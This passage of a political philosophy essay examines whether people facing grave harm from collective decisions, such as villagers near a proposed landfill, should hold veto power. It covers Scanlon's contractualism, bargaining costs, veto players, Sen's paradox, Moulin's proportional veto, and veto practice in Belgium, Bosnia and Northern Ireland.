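3. People who could reasonably reject a decision should have the power to stop it.
4. Therefore, the villager should have a veto.

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that a person could reasonably reject a decision to giving her the power to block it. Scanlon's test depends on the reasons she has, but she can use a veto, or decline to use it, whatever those reasons are. A veto can therefore give the wrong result. One villager might block a safe landfill to make the town pay her off, and another might accept a dangerous one for a month's wages despite having good reason to refuse.

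*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), an article on vetoes held by ethnic communities, addresses the first of these problems by requiring a community to justify its veto in terms that others could reasonably accept. The community's own view of its vital interests would not be decisive. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* applies the same kind of standard to governments but gives affected people no veto. Leaders must offer reasons based on principles that people seeking fair terms could not reasonably reject. They may still use bargaining or even secret operations if they justify these methods at some point in a deliberative process.

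Scanlon's test also compares the strength of objections, which vetoes do not. Suppose the northern and southern sites would each ruin a village's water, and doing nothing would spread disease in the town. Someone then has a grave objection to every option, but the objections are unlikely to be equally grave, and the test favours the option whose strongest objection is weakest. If each group had an absolute veto, together they could rule out every option, including the least bad one.

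### Autonomy and equal worth

A third route to a veto begins with autonomy, which Angell and Huseby take to be the most plausible basis for the all-affected principle. They think people should be the authors of their own lives and at least co-authors of the collective decisions that affect them. They add a more basic idea of equal moral worth, which "bans the sacrifice of the vital interests of some, for the benefit of others". From these ideas one could argue:

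1. Collective decisions should respect each person as an author of her own life.
2. A person who loses her water, food or bodily safety can no longer direct her life.
3. Equal worth forbids others to take these things from her for their own benefit.
4. She is secure as an author of her life only if others need her agreement before they put these things at risk.
5. Therefore, she should have a veto when a decision threatens them.

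Angell and Huseby defend stakes-weighted voting and do not draw this conclusion. They use the ban on sacrifice to explain why it would be wrong to disenfranchise some people to increase the autonomy of many others. Used this way, the ban limits what a group may do to its members without authorising any member to enforce the limit. They also allow exceptions in "extreme cases". Somebody would need the authority to recognise such a case and override a veto, so the veto could not be absolute.

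The townspeople are co-authors too, but if the villagers can veto the landfill, they alone decide the matter whenever they oppose it. Stilz raises a similar objection on behalf of groups. She imagines the Navajo Nation choosing between Navajo and English-only teaching in its elementary schools. She thinks this choice belongs to the Navajo Nation alone, even though it affects the job prospects of English teachers from outside. If a livelihood counts as a vital interest, giving the teachers a veto would take that choice away from the Nation.

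Stilz would protect outsiders by limiting what a group has a right to do. No town has a right to poison its neighbours, so letting them veto the poisoning takes away nothing the town was entitled to. The autonomy argument is therefore strongest where the decision-maker had no right to impose the loss. But in such a case, an enforceable law against poisoning would protect the neighbours too.

### Rule by a few

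The obvious objection to a veto is that it lets a few people rule many. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* explains that majority rule seems to fit naturally with political equality because, if the minority prevails, its votes have counted for more than the majority's. In the landfill case, each of the 40 villagers would need a vote worth more than 250 ordinary ones to defeat 10,000 united townspeople in a weighted vote.

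Defenders can reply that equal power is fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. Angell and Huseby cite Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who argue that when stakes are blatantly unequal, equal power is disrespectful to people who must submit to "the will of the unconcerned or the less concerned". This is a good reason to give the villagers more power than the taxpayers, but not yet a reason to give them enough to win every time.

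A reply that fits vetoes better is that majority rule treats people as equals only if they have some prospect of being in the majority. In ethnically divided societies, where most people vote for their own community's parties, the same minority can lose repeatedly on the matters it cares about most. This is the usual argument for giving such a minority a veto. Villagers who lose a single vote about a landfill can't make the same complaint, since they may win the next vote, but foreigners have a stronger complaint because they have no vote at all.

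A veto is also easier to justify because it can only block decisions. The villagers could use it to stop the landfill, but not to make the town build them a swimming pool. This limit is less reassuring when the existing situation is itself harmful. Shapiro makes this point against the philosopher Philip Pettit, who would give all minorities strong rights to contest decisions. Shapiro argues that the status quo gets an unfair advantage unless only people whose basic interests are threatened can delay a decision.

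Restricting the veto to threatened vital interests does not entirely remove the advantage it gives its holders. Suppose a mining town depends on coal for its livelihood and vetoes a clean-air law, while smoke from the coal kills people in the next valley. The miners have a vital interest at stake, but their veto allows those deaths to continue.

### Rights and courts instead of power

Another objection is that the villagers need protection but don't need political power to get it. Stilz uses the example of Peruvian factories whose pollution blows into Bolivia. She imagines a joint vote of 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians. If nearly all the Peruvians want to protect jobs in the industry, they will outvote the Bolivians. An international commission that represented the Bolivians' interests and let them contest its decisions might protect them better, even though they would have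 no direct influence over those decisions.

This example is a strong objection to votes but a much weaker one to vetoes, because a Bolivian veto would stop the pollution whatever the Peruvians wanted. Stilz's point about fairness still applies to vetoes, since she wants a fair balance between everyone's interests that matter to justice, including Peruvian workers' interest in keeping their jobs. A commission could order the factories to fit filters and stay open, but a veto holder could only accept the pollution or block it unless the two countries struck a deal. The terms of that deal would depend on how badly each side needed it.

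The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, treats rights and political power as two ways to protect vulnerable groups. Rights rule out certain outcomes, while votes give the group more power over what gets decided. He uses "votes" broadly, to include supermajority rules and other ways a minority can block a law, so a veto is a kind of vote in his sense.

People have often had to choose between seeking substantive rights and seeking power over decisions. James Madison and his allies, who framed the United States Constitution, expected majorities to ignore a written list of rights, because the majority held both political and physical power and a minority had no stronger force to appeal to. So they tried to design a government in which threatened groups could block laws from the inside. In the segregated South, the civil rights organisation NAACP had to decide whether to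 work first for access to the ballot or for stronger substantive rights.

Levinson explains that votes give a group some influence over many issues without guaranteeing success, while rights can guarantee success on a few. A veto limited to vital interests guarantees a result on a narrow range of issues, as a right does, but its holders decide when to use it, as they do with a vote.

A right would protect the villagers as well as a veto if a law could describe the harm in advance, a court would reliably enforce the law, and the villagers would always want it enforced. A strict ban on polluting drinking water would then make a veto unnecessary. A veto works better against dangers that no lawmaker foresaw, or when the villagers might want to trade their protection for something else. But people who can't use a veto, such as small children or scattered households that haven't heard about the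 landfill, are better protected by a right.

Rights have two further advantages on Levinson's account. Small groups given more political power may hold out for excessive concessions, and some vulnerable groups, such as foreigners, fall outside the community that a state could or would enfranchise. However, people generally believe that voting arrangements survive hostile majorities better than rights do. That would help foreigners little, because the groups Madison had in mind were inside the government, which could not pass laws without them. A veto held from outside the government would depend on the goodwill of the powerful almost as much as a written right does.

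### Does being affected justify any say at all?

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, ask why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to take part in making it. They argue that the three answers they find in the literature, which appeal to self-government, welfare and the protection of people's interests, all fail. They conclude that people should withhold belief in the all-affected principle, look for a ground that nobody has yet identified, or both.

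The landfill case suggests that each of these grounds can fail to support a right to vote. A vote may do nothing to protect the villager's water, since 40 people lose to 10,000, and a strict regulator may protect it without asking her. One vote in 10,040 gives her hardly any control over her life. Whether her taking part makes people better off depends on what she knows and how others vote, not on how badly the landfill would affect her.

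A veto does better on two of these counts, because it can protect the villager's water and give her control over what happens to it. So an appeal to interests or self-government might justify a veto even if it doesn't justify a vote. But if a regulator protects the water equally well, her interest in clean water is no reason to prefer a veto. An appeal to welfare may count against the veto, since blocking the landfill could leave the town as a whole worse off.

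Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen also propose two grounds, equal relations and fairness, and find both deficient. Neither gives much support to an absolute veto. People have equal relations when nobody stands above anyone else. A town that can ruin a village's water without answering to the villagers stands above them, which is a reason to give the villagers some power over the decision. But an absolute veto would give the villagers the last word, and the town would have to ask their permission. Equality fits better with an arrangement in which neither side can proceed without dealing with the other.

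If fairness means giving each claim its due, it requires comparing claims. The villagers' claim is much stronger than a taxpayer's and so deserves more influence, but an absolute veto gives the taxpayers' claims no influence once the villagers object. That would be fair only if a threat to a vital interest cancelled every smaller claim. The argument about small gains already rests on that premise, so fairness adds no independent support. Fairness might instead require the town to share the burden, for example by paying for a better lining or a new water supply, and the villagers could reasonably hold up the work until it did.

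### When a delay is enough

Most of these arguments support only a suspensive veto. Shapiro wants insiders to look for solutions that vulnerable people can accept, and a power to delay makes them do that. He admits that no government can force people to deliberate in good faith and that they may merely bargain, but he thinks even poor bargaining is better than domination. Belgium has a device of this kind, called the "alarm bell". Either of the main language groups in the federal parliament can use it against a bill it thinks will harm its vital interests. The bill then stops for 30 days while the government looks for a solution acceptable to both groups.

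Scanlon's test also supports a delay, because the villagers' objection deserves an answer and finding out whether it is reasonable takes time. The test supports a permanent block only once someone has compared their complaint with everyone else's and found it the strongest. Equal relations and fairness favour negotiation too.

The autonomy argument supports a final veto when a decision concerns one person's body. A patient who refuses an experimental operation needs her refusal to be final, since delaying the operation for a month and then performing it anyway would not protect her. A landfill affects many people who are all entitled to direct their own lives, so in that case autonomy supports a delay and a negotiation rather than a final veto.

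Only the argument about small gains supports an absolute veto over a collective decision, and only if the threatened loss is grave, reasonably likely and irreversible, and the people who would gain have nothing comparable at stake. The threatened people must also have some reason to want the option of consenting, because otherwise a ban would work just as well.

A suspensive veto that lasts only a fixed time gives little protection against irreversible losses. If the town can build the landfill after waiting 30 days, the villagers will lose their water a month later. When a loss would be irreversible, the delay should last until a reviewing body, such as a court or an independent commission, has decided whether the villagers' claim is valid. The villagers could then halt construction, but the reviewing body would decide whether the halt continues.

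## How a veto changes collective decisions

A town that needs one village's agreement to build a landfill only has to satisfy that village. If a dozen groups can each stop the project, the town has to satisfy all of them, and each additional veto makes that much harder.

### How quickly vetoes add up

Suppose that *n* veto holders each block a proposal with probability *q*, independently of one another. All of them let it through with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one blocks it is

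1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each holder blocks one proposal in twenty (*q* = 0.05), 20 holders together block about 64 percent of proposals. With 195 holders, roughly the number of states in the world, they block over 99.9 percent. For half of proposals to get past 195 holders, each could block no more than about one in 280.

Real veto holders are rarely independent. If all 195 always agreed, they would together block only 5 percent of proposals, and if they formed ten blocs whose members always acted together, they would block about 40 percent. But correlation can also make blocking more likely. Suppose a landfill has to go next to one of 20 neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood blocks only the site next to it. Each blocks just one site in twenty, but together they block them all, so the landfill never gets built. Burdens that must fall on somebody tend to produce this pattern.

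The formula also takes the proposals as given. A town that expects the villagers to block an unlined landfill probably won't propose one, so a veto can change decisions a great deal even if nobody ever uses it.

One way to lower *q* is to separate voting against a proposal from blocking it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that majority rule with a veto is better than unanimity. One advantage is that a person with mild doubts can vote no and leave the decision to the majority, whereas under unanimity her no vote would stop the proposal.

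Bargaining can also reduce the number of failed proposals, because a veto holder who would have blocked one may accept compensation. If bargaining took no time or resources, a proposal would fail only when the objectors' losses were greater than everyone else's gains. In practice, it can take a great deal of both.

### The cost of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made these costs central to their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine a person choosing a decision rule before she knows which decisions will come up. She faces two costs that depend on how many people must agree.

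In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a person comparing voting rules weighs two things. The first is the harm that other people's decisions may do to her, which they call external costs. This falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because she can then block anything that would hurt her. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement. This rises as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity, when the others can no longer replace a stubborn person with someone more willing. The best rule for her has the lowest total of the two.

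Suppose, for illustration, that a share *s* of the group must agree, and that one member faces an external cost of 100 × (1 − *s*) from other people's decisions and a cost of 4 ÷ (1 − *s*) from reaching agreement. Her total cost is about 50 + 8 = 58 under majority rule and 5 + 80 = 85 under a 95 percent rule. The best rule for her requires 80 percent to agree, with a total cost of 20 + 20 = 40. If other people's decisions could do her four times as much harm, the best rule would require 90 percent. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion about decisions that could do someone severe damage, such as changes to property rights. They think a rational person would accept only a rule close to unanimity for these decisions, and might prefer no collective decision at all.

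Requiring slightly less than unanimity can greatly reduce bargaining. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, describes towns in which the owners of 20 percent of the nearby properties can block an exception to the zoning rules. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn could hold out for the entire gain from the project. Under the 20 percent rule, an owner who turns down a reasonable offer risks getting nothing, because too few neighbours may join her protest.

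Supermajority rules are a poor way to protect a small group because they count how many people agree without specifying which people. In an electorate of 10,040, the 40 villagers could block a landfill only if the rule required more than 99.6 percent to agree, and then any other 40 voters could block it too. A veto for the villagers alone protects them equally well and leaves everyone else free to decide by majority.

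It still matters whether the village has one veto or 40. If each villager has her own veto and independently blocks one proposal in twenty, together they will block about 87 percent of proposals. If the village has a single veto and decides by majority vote when to use it, the town has far less bargaining to do, but 21 villagers can give away the water of the other 19.

Buchanan and Tullock see no good rule for deeply divided communities, because agreement is hard to reach but people have real reason to fear decisions made without them. The two would leave more matters to private choice, which doesn't help the villagers if a private company owns the landfill.

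### Why the status quo has an advantage

Even when bargaining is easy, vetoes limit which changes are possible. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The "winset" is the set of options that could replace the status quo under the existing rules.

Suppose a river authority lets factories discharge 60 tonnes of waste a year, and each veto player prefers whichever limit is closest to its own ideal. An environmental group whose ideal is 20 tonnes would accept any limit below 60. A fishing village whose ideal is 40 would accept any limit between 20 and 60, so when both must agree, the winset (the limits that could replace the current one) is also between 20 and 60. If a factory town with an ideal of 55 must agree too, the winset shrinks to limits between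 50 and 60. A fourth player with an ideal of 70 would accept only a limit above 60, so no new limit would be acceptable to all four.

A new veto player can remove options from the winset but can't add any, so adding one never makes policy easier to change. It doesn't always make change harder, because the newcomer may already accept everything the others could agree on, as a player with an ideal of 30 tonnes would have done with the environmental group and the fishing village. Tsebelis shows that the winset also shrinks, or stays the same, as one player moves further from another along the same line.

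Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, since that depends on whether people like the status quo. We can't be neutral about stability when a veto is meant to protect vital interests, because the status quo may be what is ruining people. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove a cost. On that view, a villager who dies because someone blocked a water-treatment plant has lost as much as one who dies because the town built a landfill.

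Conditions can still change after a veto blocks a proposal. An old dump may leak more each year, and a disease may spread while people negotiate. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", and that a system needs to be able to act when the default is harmful.

One way to let people veto an existing arrangement that harms them is to give it an end date. If the licence for a town's dump expires every five years, the town has to propose keeping the dump open, and the people it poisons can block the renewal. But if others can block a replacement site, the town may have no lawful place for its waste.

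### Selling consent

Someone with a veto can demand payment for agreeing. Suppose the landfill would save the town £1 million, and piping clean water to the 40 villagers would cost £10,000 each, or £400,000 in total, leaving £600,000 to share. If each villager has a veto and holds out for £30,000, the town would have to pay £1.2 million, which is more than it would save. The deal collapses, even though a different one would have left everyone better off. Each villager would like to sign last, because the last to sign can demand whatever is left of the savings.

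A villager could demand something unrelated to water in exchange for her veto, such as a new road, a job for her cousin or the town's support in another dispute. Holders of real vetoes have sometimes done this. Unlike clean water, a job for her cousin doesn't remove the danger that justified her veto. If she gives up the veto for the job, either the danger was less grave than she claimed or she is poor enough to accept the danger.

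The advantage may grow when the same people bargain repeatedly. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* analyses a game in which legislators, one of whom has a veto, repeatedly divide a fixed sum. Each division remains in force until they agree on another. The veto player eventually gets almost all of the money, whatever the initial division and however patient the legislators are, though patience slows the process. Roughly, this happens because a majority can take money from any legislator except the veto player, who would have to consent.

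A veto limited to vital interests should earn its holder less than a general veto, because the holder can't block every division of money. How much less depends on whether someone checks claims that a vital interest is at stake. Requiring any deal to protect everyone exposed to the danger would also rule out deals made only of unrelated favours, but it would forbid some harmless trades and would probably miss favours that the town returns in a later vote.

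Competition also limits the price. If the town has two possible sites and each village can block only its own, the town can turn to the second village when the first asks too much. The price then falls towards an amount that would just compensate the people who live near the landfill. The poorest village may ask for the least because its residents can least afford to refuse the money, so the waste could end up there.

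### When every option ruins someone

Suppose the town's old dump gives each of 60 people in a southern village a 1-in-100 chance of dying. Moving it to the only other site would take the fields from which 40 people in a northern village make their living. On the points scale used for the landfill, a death is a loss of 1,000 points and a lost livelihood 300, so everyone in both villages passes the significance threshold. If each village can block whatever threatens it, the southerners will veto keeping the dump and the northerners will veto moving it.

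The economist Amartya Sen found a related conflict between individual rights and collective choice. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a modest idea of liberty, that some things, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back, should be up to you even if a majority disagrees. Sen proves that no rule for collective choice can at once work whatever people's preferences are, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

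Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* discusses his best-known example. There is one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to have to read it, would next like to read it herself, and would least like it to go unread. The options then form a circle:

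- "Nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", because what the prude reads is up to him.
- "The neighbour reads it" beats "nobody reads it", because what she reads is up to her.
- "The prude reads it" beats "the neighbour reads it", because both of them prefer it.

Whichever option society chooses, another one beats it.

Vetoes avoid this circle if they all lead back to one fixed default. A veto holder will block a proposal in favour of the default only if she prefers the default, in which case not everyone prefers the proposal. This consistency therefore comes with a bias toward the status quo. But it holds only while nobody can block the default, and in the dump case the southerners can. Their conflict with the northerners is also more direct than Sen's, because both villages claim the final say over the same pair of options, so it doesn't depend on anyone having nosy preferences.

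Basing vetoes on freedom from domination doesn't avoid the problem. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that Pettit's account of freedom is formally so similar to Sen's that it is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

Somebody therefore has to settle the conflict between the villages, and there are at least four ways to do it.

| Way out | Result for the dump | What could change the result |
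|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | It stays | The town had built the northern site first |
| Choose the smaller worst loss | It stays if expected losses count (10 points against 300) | Counting the worst thing that could happen to anyone (1,000 points against 300) |
| Rank the interests | It moves, if survival ranks above livelihood | A different ranking |
| Vote among those above the threshold | It moves, by 60 votes to 40 | Another 21 northerners |

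Keeping the status quo requires no judge, so it is useful as a temporary measure. If made permanent, it favours whichever village the town happened to spare first and gives the northerners no reason to negotiate.

Choosing the smaller worst loss fits Scanlon's idea of comparing the strongest individual objections. The difficulty is deciding whether to compare expected or actual losses. Each southerner has a 99 percent chance of surviving, so her expected loss is much smaller than a northerner's. But there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one of the 60 will die, and that person's actual loss would be far greater than the loss of a field.

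A ranking of interests that people agree on in advance is harder to skew in favour of one side. But if survival always came first, a one-in-a-million risk of death would outweigh the certain loss of 40 livelihoods, unless the significance threshold excluded such a small risk. A ranking also can't settle a conflict in which both villages stand to lose the same thing, such as their water.

A vote among those above the threshold at least excludes taxpayers who have only £10 at stake. But the northerners still lose their fields because there are only 40 of them, which is the problem the veto was supposed to solve.

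The town should probably first consider which losses it can compensate for. It can buy the northerners other fields, but it can't compensate someone who has died. That favours moving the dump, provided the northerners get their new land first. When the losses are equally grave and hard to repair, the number of people on each side may be the only difference left, and a vote among them seems acceptable.

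### A veto in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a veto that can't produce a deadlock. The idea behind Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, is that a group with a given share of the voters should be able to block roughly the same share of the options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the exact rule. With *m* options and *n* voters, a coalition of *t* voters can block

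⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The coalition can exclude an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options and it has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The options that no coalition can exclude are called the proportional veto core.

In Ianovski and Kondratev's opening example, 100 people choose between *a*, *b* and *c*. Sixty of them rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote would choose *a*, the worst option for 40 people. Under the proportional veto, 3 × 40/100 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, and subtracting one gives the number of options the 40 can block. They block *a*. The 60 can also block one option, since 1.8 rounds up to 2, and they block *c*. That leaves *b*, which is nobody's worst option. Ianovski and Kondratev remark that *a* might be the right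 choice if the vote were for a president who needs majority support, but would be unlikely to stop the violence if the options were settlements of an armed conflict.

Moulin proved that at least one option always survives. Intuitively, each voter has slightly fewer than *m*/*n* vetoes, so all *n* voters together can't veto all *m* options. No rule that treats voters alike could give groups more blocking power and still guarantee that an option survives.

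Under Moulin's rule, voters can jointly block an option only if they prefer the *same* alternatives to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why this requirement is essential, using two voters who rank three options in opposite orders. Each can block her last choice. If they could also jointly block the middle option because each preferred something else to it, no option would be left. Moulin's rule prevents this because the two voters prefer different options to the middle one.

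This kind of veto need not give the status quo any special protection. Ianovski and Kondratev trace the idea to a procedure that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter suggests one option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least until one is left. Voters can therefore strike out a harmful status quo just as they can a harmful proposal.

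However, a proportional veto works only if the options include a compromise. If the two villages must choose between keeping the dump and moving it, the 60 southerners can block one option and the 40 northerners can't block any, which is majority rule. If the town adds an expensive plan to seal the old dump, each village can block one of the three options. The sealing plan will remain as long as neither village ranks it last.

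Allocating vetoes by group size also leaves very small groups with no veto. In an electorate of 10,040 choosing among five sites, 40 villagers can't block any site. They could block one only if there were at least 252 options. Ianovski and Kondratev's smaller example, with five options, shows the same dilution. With four voters, each can block one option alone, and only one option survives. When a fifth voter joins, nobody can block anything alone, and four options survive.

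### Stakes instead of head counts

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) sets out a general version of the rule in which voters and options can both have unequal weights, with each set of weights adding up to 1. A coalition can block an option if the coalition's weight is greater than 1 minus the total weight of the options that all its members prefer to it. Voters can therefore be weighted in proportion to their stakes instead of counted equally.

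Suppose there are five possible sites for the waste, and each would ruin the livelihoods of a different village of 40 people. Each village then has 40 × 300 = 12,000 points at stake. The 10,000 taxpayers each have £10 at stake, worth 0.02 points, or 200 points in total. Each village therefore has about 19.9 percent of the total weight. If the five sites have equal weight, a village needs more than 20 percent to block its own, so every village falls just short. If they could all block their own sites, there would be nowhere to put the waste.

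Suppose the town adds a sixth option, a treatment plant that costs more but ruins nobody. A village now needs only just over one sixth of the weight (16.7 percent) to block its own site. All five villages can do so, which leaves only the treatment plant. The taxpayers have 0.3 percent of the weight and can't block it. This result is much better than what five absolute vetoes would produce in the first case or a majority vote would probably produce in the second.

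Weighting votes by stakes can also give a group too much power. If only one of the five sites threatens anyone, the village next to it has over 98 percent of the weight and can block every site but its favourite. The village would then choose the site for the whole town, though it only needs to keep the landfill away from its own fields.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collective consent, adapts the proportional veto so that a voter can help block an option only if she finds it unacceptable. As a remedy, a vital-interests version could let people help block only the options that put them above the significance threshold. The village could then block only the site beside it. At least one option would still survive, because this restriction only takes away blocking power.

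When Dong and colleagues tested their adapted veto on several data sets, it failed to block some very unpopular options. In each of the nine political elections they examined, it accepted at least one candidate whom fewer than half the voters approved of. In the median election, the least popular candidate it accepted had only 4 percent approval. They therefore propose a stronger version that compares the size of an objecting group with the number of people who approve of the option. A group of 20 in 100 could then block a quarter of the options instead of a fifth, and a majority could block anything it found unacceptable. However, the stronger version can block every option, so it loses the main advantage of Moulin's rule. The weaker version seems better for protecting vital interests, since voters can reject unpopular options later in an ordinary vote.

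What a group can block under a proportional veto depends on who writes the list of options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to choose statements that a divided group can accept. Its example is a text generator that produces neutral summaries 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. Even a small minority can block the insults, because the insults make up so little of the list. If they made up half the list, the minority could not block them all.

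A town could exploit this by listing ten versions of one village's site, differing only in fence colour. With the other four sites and the treatment plant, the list would have 15 options, and the village would need more than two thirds of the weight to get rid of all ten versions. Giving the ten versions the combined weight of one option would solve the problem, but someone other than the town would have to decide which options were the same.

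A group may also suffer a little from each of many government decisions. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) extend the proportional veto to packages of several options. They have in mind burdens such as funding cuts, where preventing any group from suffering too many cuts makes more sense than giving each group its "favourite" one. They prove that a package satisfying their rule always exists, but no known method can quickly confirm, in every large case, that a given package leaves no group with a valid objection. Checking an objection from one named group is much easier, so a reviewing body could rule on the complaints it receives even if it couldn't certify that no other group had a valid one.

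## Who may use a veto and who checks the claim

The rules for a veto over a landfill must specify who holds it, what the holder must claim in order to use it, and whether anyone may reject that claim. The holder could be a person, a group, a government or a trustee. Societies divided by language, religion or nationality have tried several arrangements, with very different results.

### Individuals, groups, governments and trustees

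If each villager has her own veto, nobody else can trade away her safety. Individual vetoes suit decisions about one person's body, but 40 villagers with separate vetoes would together block most landfills.

A rule could instead require several villagers, say ten of the 40, to object together. Suppose a landfill is harmless, but each villager still has a 1-in-20 chance of objecting, independently of the others. Ten or more will object only about once in 50,000 cases. If the landfill is dangerous enough to give each villager an even chance of objecting, ten or more will object over 99.9 percent of the time. Real villagers talk to one another, so a false rumour could easily produce ten objections. The rule still stops one villager with a groundless objection from blocking a project, and the villagers need no leader to use it. Swiss voters have a national version of this power, because enough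 signatures will force a referendum on a new law. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* treats that as a veto held by the voting public.

An organised group, such as a village council or an ethnic party, can hire experts, negotiate and keep its side of a bargain, but its leaders may not share its members' interests. In Burundi, politicians from the Tutsi minority rarely use their veto. *Veto Rights* warns against reading this as restraint, because these politicians have weak links to Tutsi voters and disagree among themselves, and some of the real decisions now happen outside formal institutions.

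Governments have scientists, lawyers and diplomats, and other states already know how to deal with governments. But a government also answers to many people who are not in danger, and some of those people may gain from the project.

A trustee acts for people who can't object themselves, such as small children or households that haven't heard about the landfill. The people she represents usually can't dismiss her, and whoever appoints her can choose someone compliant. Northern Ireland's children's commissioner is a kind of trustee, but she has no veto. In June 2026 unionist members of the regional Assembly used a veto procedure against raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, or to 12 for the most serious offences, as NI4Kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility* reported. The commissioner could only urge them to reconsider.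 Her office, NICCY, warned in *Commissioner welcomes publication of the Criminal Justice Inspection NI's report* that the most disadvantaged children would suffer the consequences.

In the landfill case, the villagers themselves seem the best holders of the veto. They could use it by collecting a minimum number of signatures, with a trustee acting for those who can't sign. A government could help them make their case, but it is harder to say whether the government should also be able to use or waive the veto on their behalf.

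### When a government doesn't speak for the people in danger

Suppose a state plans a dam that would dry up the fields of 40,000 farmers in a downstream country ruled by a dictator. If the dictator holds the veto, he might accept £50 million not to use it and keep all the money. He might also veto a harmless dam to embarrass a rival, citing the needs of farmers whom his own army has driven off their land.

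False consent and false objections need different remedies. The dictator's objection may be the only protection the farmers have, so it should be enough to halt the dam while a reviewing body seeks evidence from the farmers. His consent should not count unless the farmers confirm it, for example in a secret ballot run by outsiders. If he refuses to allow the ballot, the reviewing body should presume that the farmers don't consent. They might then lose a deal they would have liked, but that is usually less serious than losing their only field.

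An elected government can fail the farmers too. If ten million city dwellers would get cheap electricity from the dam, their government may sacrifice the interests of 40,000 farmers and still win the next election. The reviewing body therefore has to ask whether a government represents the people in danger, rather than whether the country is a democracy.

### What the holder must claim

A constitution can set the trigger for a veto in three main ways. It can list the subjects the veto covers, such as language, schools and water. It can let the holder declare that a vital interest is at stake, with no further check. Or it can require both this declaration and a justificatory test, in which the holder gives reasons that a reviewing body may reject.

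A fixed list is predictable, and it prevents a community from vetoing anything it dislikes. However, *Veto Rights* points out that the parties to a constitutional agreement may each push for the longest list they can get. Interests also change, and reopening a constitution in a divided society can cause the conflict the veto was supposed to prevent. A list doesn't entirely remove the need for a judge. If it includes "drinking water", somebody still has to decide whether that covers a road through the hills where the river rises.

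The holder's own declaration can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. It also allows for the possibility that villagers know things about their river that the town doesn't. But if holders lose nothing by declaring an interest vital, they have an incentive to declare more and more interests vital.

A justificatory test keeps this flexibility and discourages baseless claims, provided people trust whoever applies it. It could also work alongside a list of subjects. A veto on a listed subject would stand unless the reviewing body found a good reason to reject it. On any other subject, the veto holder would have to show that a vital interest was at stake.

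### Belgium and Bosnia

A language group in Belgium can use the alarm bell by declaration, without passing any test, but the groups hardly ever do. This is probably because both groups sit in the government that the procedure can bring down, so neither can use it without hurting itself. During the 30-day halt, a cabinet with equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers has to find a solution unanimously, and if it fails, the government will almost certainly have to resign. Herenda, in a thesis comparing three countries' vetoes, says that the procedure led to the fall of a government in 2010.

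Bosnia and Herzegovina has two vetoes that can be compared. The country consists of two largely self-governing regions, called entities: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, which Bosniaks and Croats share. In the lower house of the national parliament, a decision needs the support of at least a third of the members from each entity. Republika Srpska has 14 of the 42 seats, so ten of its members can block a decision without giving any reason. Serb parties have used this "entity voting" many times to weaken the central state and strengthen their entity's autonomy.

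The upper house has a separate veto for "vital national interests". A claim goes first to a committee of the parliament and then, if the dispute continues, to the Constitutional Court, where the parties have to justify it. Parties use this veto far less often than the one in the lower house. *Veto Rights* suggests that the review process is the reason, and this may well be right. The low number of claims may also partly reflect how easily Serb parties can block a decision in the lower house, where they don't have to explain themselves.

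In Belgium, the veto is rarely used even though no one reviews its use. The two countries suggest that parties use a veto less when doing so has a consequence they want to avoid, such as a court hearing or the loss of their seats in government.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 set up an Assembly in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Thirty of the Assembly's 90 members, from at least two parties, can sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal, which then needs cross-community support instead of a simple majority. This usually means that 60 percent of the members voting must vote in favor, including at least 40 percent of unionists and 40 percent of nationalists.

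*Veto Rights* counts 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017 and gives the subjects of 75 of them. It divides these by whether they seem to reflect a genuine concern for a community's vital interests.

| Subject | Petitions | Apparent concern for a community's vital interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 13 | Yes |
| Local government reform | 10 | Yes |
| Irish language | 9 | Yes |
| Flags | 4 | Yes |
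| Bill of Rights | 2 | Yes |
| Welfare reform | 19 | No |
| Planning reform | 7 | No |
| Same-sex marriage | 5 | No |
| Travellers' rights | 4 | No |
| Abortion | 2 | No |

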